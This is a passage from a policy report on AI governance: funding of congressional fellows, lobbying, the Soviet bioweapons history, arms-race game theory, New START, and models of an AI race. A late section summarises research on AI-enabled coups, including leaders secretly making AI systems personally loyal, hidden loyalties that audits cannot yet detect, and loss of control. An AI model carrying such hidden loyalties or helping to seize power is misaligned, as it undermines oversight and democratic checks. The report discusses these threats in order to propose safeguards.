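Open Philanthropy and Horizon replied that the programme existed to bring technical expertise into government and did not promote a particular policy. Horizon runs the fellowship, and the host offices decide whether to accept a fellow and what work to assign.

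The reply addresses only the charge that the foundation gives fellows instructions. A funder can also influence policy by paying for people who already care about a subject, because an office with no other expert will tend to listen to the fellow. Congress's ethics rules are meant to stop fellows from doing work that benefits their sponsor, but they are better suited to a sponsor seeking a contract than to one promoting a cause. The objection about competition is weaker against current proposals, because the heaviest duties in the FRONTIER Act fall on the largest developers. Whether existential risk deserves the attention is a question of evidence, and a fellow may be right about it regardless of who pays the salary.

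80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* recommends fellowships as one of the best ways into policy. It also warns that newcomers can do harm by tying AI safety to one political camp, by giving the impression that the risks are under control, or by holding back very beneficial technology. It says mistakes in government are harder to reverse than a misguided think-tank report. 80,000 Hours has received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

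A sensible rule would require each office to publish who pays its fellows and to keep them off bills their funder is lobbying on. But some offices would then lose their only AI expert on the bills that most need one, unless Congress paid for a replacement.

### Company money

The same rule should apply to industry. In December 2023 Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped pay for an additional group of AI fellows that AAAS placed in Congress. Unlike most foundations, these companies have a direct financial interest in AI rules.

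Fellows are a small part of the industry's influence. Meta alone spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, on all subjects. Companies often hire former congressional aides as lobbyists, partly for their personal connections. 80,000 Hours cites research showing that when a senator leaves office, lobbyists who used to work for that senator lose an average of 24% of their revenue. These lobbyists know as much about their subject as before, so clients were evidently paying partly for the connection. People also move from industry to Congress, and some firms have paid employees six-figure bonuses shortly before they left to work for congressional leaders.

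Campaign money on AI grew quickly before the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee whose main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025. It favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. This donation may reduce the funding imbalance, but Anthropic is still paying to influence rules it will have to follow.

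Nobody has good evidence yet of how this spending affects AI legislation. The access experiment suggests that donors will find it easier to meet senior people, and the lobbying experiments suggest that their arguments won't automatically persuade anyone in those meetings. But election spending can work without a meeting, because a member who sees a colleague attacked over an AI bill may decide not to sponsor one. That decision leaves no record, so a study of votes would miss it.

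Congress could depend less on companies and philanthropists if it employed more experts of its own. Until 1995 it had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff wrote detailed studies for committees of both parties. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, or roughly $45 million at today's prices, about a third of what Leading the Future raised in 2025. Republicans closed it to save money, and some members had complained that its reports took too long. A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office has since taken on some of this work. An office meant to advise on AI would have to answer many questions within weeks and pay its specialists enough to keep them from leaving for the companies they were studying.

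## How governments create risk, and what one country cannot do alone

Better advice helps only if a government wants to lower risk, and governments have created several of the gravest dangers. The United States and the Soviet Union made nearly all of the world's nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union secretly built a biological arsenal far larger than any terrorist group has built. The officials responsible mostly believed they were protecting their countries from each other, so no government could easily give up its weapons alone.

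### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969 President Nixon ended American work on offensive biological weapons and ordered the stockpiles destroyed, as *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* recounts. The United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It took effect in 1975 and bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but it does not provide for routine inspections.

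The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its bioweapons programme. In April 1974 it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian agency whose network employed 30,000 to 40,000 people in research institutes, pilot plants and factories that could also make weapons. Its scientists engineered bacteria to resist several antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the agency, later said that the Soviet military kept about 20 tonnes of smallpox virus, though nobody has independently confirmed that figure.

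Western governments did not learn the scale of the programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. He described a programme ten times larger than they had suspected. Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, confirmed his account.

The best-known accident happened in 1979 at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours without one. The wind carried spores over a ceramics factory and nearby homes. Soviet reports counted 96 cases and 66 deaths. Later counts put the deaths at 68 or more, and witnesses spoke of about 105. The true number is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. The government blamed contaminated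 meat until 1992, when President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

*High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes this as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the treaty took effect, but says there were almost certainly others. The outbreak stayed local because anthrax rarely spreads between people. A similar mistake with smallpox could have started an epidemic, since the world had just stopped vaccinating against it.

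Alibek also said he had believed until late 1991 that the Americans were running a secret programme too. The treaty gave Soviet officials no way to find out that they were wrong. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and defensive laboratories.

### When protection looks like a threat

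Steps that make one country safer tend to make others less safe, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. Jervis gave the classic account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). In May 2026, for example, China and Russia said that President Trump's planned Golden Dome missile shield threatened global stability, according to GDN Online.

Their objection has some logic. Suppose a country has 600 warheads and expects a surprise attack to destroy nine-tenths of them, leaving 60 for retaliation. A shield that stopped 80% of those would let 12 through, and the country would need 3,000 warheads to get 60 through again. A shield could therefore save lives in a small or accidental attack and still leave the world with thousands more weapons.

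### A two-country arms race

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives simple numbers for a nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a country that builds them while its rival does not can take 2 from the rival. If both build, both pay the cost and neither gains anything. Each cell shows A's result and then B's:

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
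| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **A builds** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

A and B each do better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and end up with −1, though both would prefer 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Reducing the gain from being first can end the race. If a country building alone could take only 0.5, it would end up at −0.5, so neither country would want to build. Missile submarines similarly reduce the gain from striking first, because the attacker still faces retaliation.

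Verification can also change the result. Suppose inspectors catch a secret programme with probability *d*, early enough for the other country to build as well. The expected result of cheating is then:

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

A country gains by cheating only if inspectors catch fewer than half of all cheaters. If building alone were worth 10 instead of 2, inspectors would have to catch nine in ten to deter cheating, so a large gain from being first makes verification much harder. Even good inspectors can't start an agreement, because a country that expects its rival to build still does better by building.

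### Nuclear arms after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. It capped each country at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each 18 inspections a year, but inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of an informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months.

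Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that the United States instead wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and that the two governments were not talking. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that talks had still not begun in late September.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They repeated that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no date for it and did not commit to cutting weapons, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

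The United States does not want to limit its nuclear arsenal while China builds up. China replies that its own arsenal is far smaller. Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Limits are also harder to set among three countries. If the United States insists on matching Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on matching the United States, both demands cannot be met unless China has no warheads.

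The end of the caps has probably not made a first strike much more attractive, because the country attacked could still retaliate from its submarines. Extra warheads would add little to what either country can already destroy, so Washington would have given up little by accepting the Russian offer. However, both countries have spare warheads in storage that they could load onto existing missiles. Without inspections or exchanges of data, each has more reason to assume the other is doing so.

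### AI competition with China

An out-of-control AI system could harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add this shared harm to the arms race model. In their version, one of two countries will develop an AI that can do most human work, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. If a country's gain from hurrying is greater than the shared harm, both hurry. If the harm is greater, the two can settle into mutual caution, but they can also stay in a race, because neither gains by being the only careful one.

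The LessWrong essay calculates how likely disaster has to be before mutual restraint is stable. If winning is a gain of W and disaster is a loss of D, the threshold is W / (W + D). A government that thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good should prefer a mutual pause once the chance of disaster passes 10%. If disaster would be only as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50%. Stability depends on what leaders believe, and the essay notes that Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

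*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models whether a government would be willing to slow down alone. It assumes that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Its formulas give the thresholds below for two evenly matched countries. A country prefers to pause only when the harm from a loss of control, divided by the benefit of a safe win, exceeds the threshold.

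| | Winner takes everything | Winner's advantage 30% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Rival also pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Rival keeps racing | 8.9 | 5.9 |

A government therefore has to fear catastrophe much more to stop alone than to stop with others. Two employees of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, co-wrote the paper, but anyone can rerun its formulas with other assumptions.

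People who oppose one country slowing down alone worry most about the balance of power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a country that pauses loses security at once if its rival continues, whereas the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future. Slowing down could also raise the total risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower six months behind. In the model, some rules that made the leader's AI safer raised the global chance of catastrophe, because they let the follower catch up late in the race, when AI systems were most powerful.

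Senators Bernie Sanders and Elissa Slotkin want to pause anyway. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a related case against racing. They argue that if advanced AI would bring a decisive military advantage, a race makes war between great powers more likely and raises the risks of losing control of AI and undermining democracy. A country about to lose such a race might attack before its rival finished.

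Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants chip controls to slow China down, but according to Newsweek, he would accept a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thinks is unlikely. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, though that does not make his case for the controls wrong.

The case for a leader slowing down alone depends heavily on how much the follower copies it. In Gan's scenario, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's discoveries, so when the leader stops, the follower slows down too and needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. These inputs are assumptions, but they suggest that a leader can delay briefly to test a dangerous model without being overtaken, while a halt of several years would need an agreement.

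Gan's model also shows why such an agreement might not last. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster and inspectors have less time to notice. In the example, cooperation holds for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much the first country to defect would improve its chance of winning. On that test, rules that keep both countries at a similar level are safer than rules that leave one of them ready to pull ahead quickly.

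### AI and the seizure of power

A government that wins an AI race could also use its systems against opponents at home. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, the coup against Gorbachev collapsed after KGB commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Drones and AI agents might let a government use force without depending on people who could refuse.

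*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how the head of a government or an AI company could use AI to seize power. Such a leader could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might resist. The leader could also secretly make AI systems personally loyal before the army or civil service came to rely on them, or keep the best systems for their own planning, surveillance and cyberattacks. A regime that no longer needed its subjects' work or obedience might last a very long time.

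Proposed safeguards mostly try to stop any small group from controlling the strongest systems alone:

- Developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the developers' own executives.
- Outside auditors check models for hidden loyalties.
- The military buys from several suppliers, so that one compromised model cannot disable or control everything.
- Legislatures and courts get access to models as capable as the executive's, and inspectors can see records of how officials use theirs.

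Nobody can yet reliably detect a well-hidden loyalty in an AI model, and an executive branch can refuse to show its records. A model trained to refuse illegal orders also needs some way to judge what is legal in a fast-moving crisis.

Weak governments can also create risk. After the Soviet collapse, Russia struggled to pay the people who guarded its weapons, which is partly why US senators Nunn and Lugar wanted the United States to send money. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a future technology let small groups cause mass destruction, preventing that destruction might require far more effective policing and international governance. A government that cannot inspect AI companies cannot stop one of them from seizing power.

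These two worries conflict less than they appear to. Someone planning a coup would gain a lot from exclusive, secret use of the strongest models, but little from the power to test a model and block its release. A country can therefore give a regulator strong powers to block models while dividing control over their use. Surveillance is the hardest case, because a system built to find bioterrorists can also be used to find dissidents.

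### What one country can still do

A country that controls a bottleneck in a supply chain can affect what others build. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to print the most advanced chips at scale. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept these machines out of China since 2019. In Gan's model, a follower takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. Controls like these, or the chip measures before Congress, can therefore make it easier for the leader to be cautious. But they also push China to build its own machines, and they lower risk only if the leading country uses the extra time for safety.

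A country with a large market can also change what companies do elsewhere. After the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main rights to customers worldwide. Companies do this when one version of a product is cheaper than several. That suggests rules on how developers train and secure a model will spread further than rules on filters, because a company can switch filters off by country. A company may instead avoid the market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some of its AI models from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty.

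Smaller countries can set examples. The United States followed Britain in creating an AI testing institute, and Roussel and colleagues note that other governments agreed in May 2024 to form a network of such institutes. Disarmament is riskier to copy than a testing institute, which costs little and gives a rival no advantage. Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons helped to produce a treaty, but it did not stop the Soviet biological weapons programme.

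Of the ways a government can lower risk, resilience depends least on what other governments do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand AI-enabled attacks whoever wins the race to build AGI and however fast it goes. Finland has shelter space for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people and keeps emergency stocks of grain. Food stores and vaccines threaten nobody, so a rival has little reason to respond by building weapons. They would save many lives in a pandemic or a distant nuclear war but offer much less protection against an AI system that people could no longer control.
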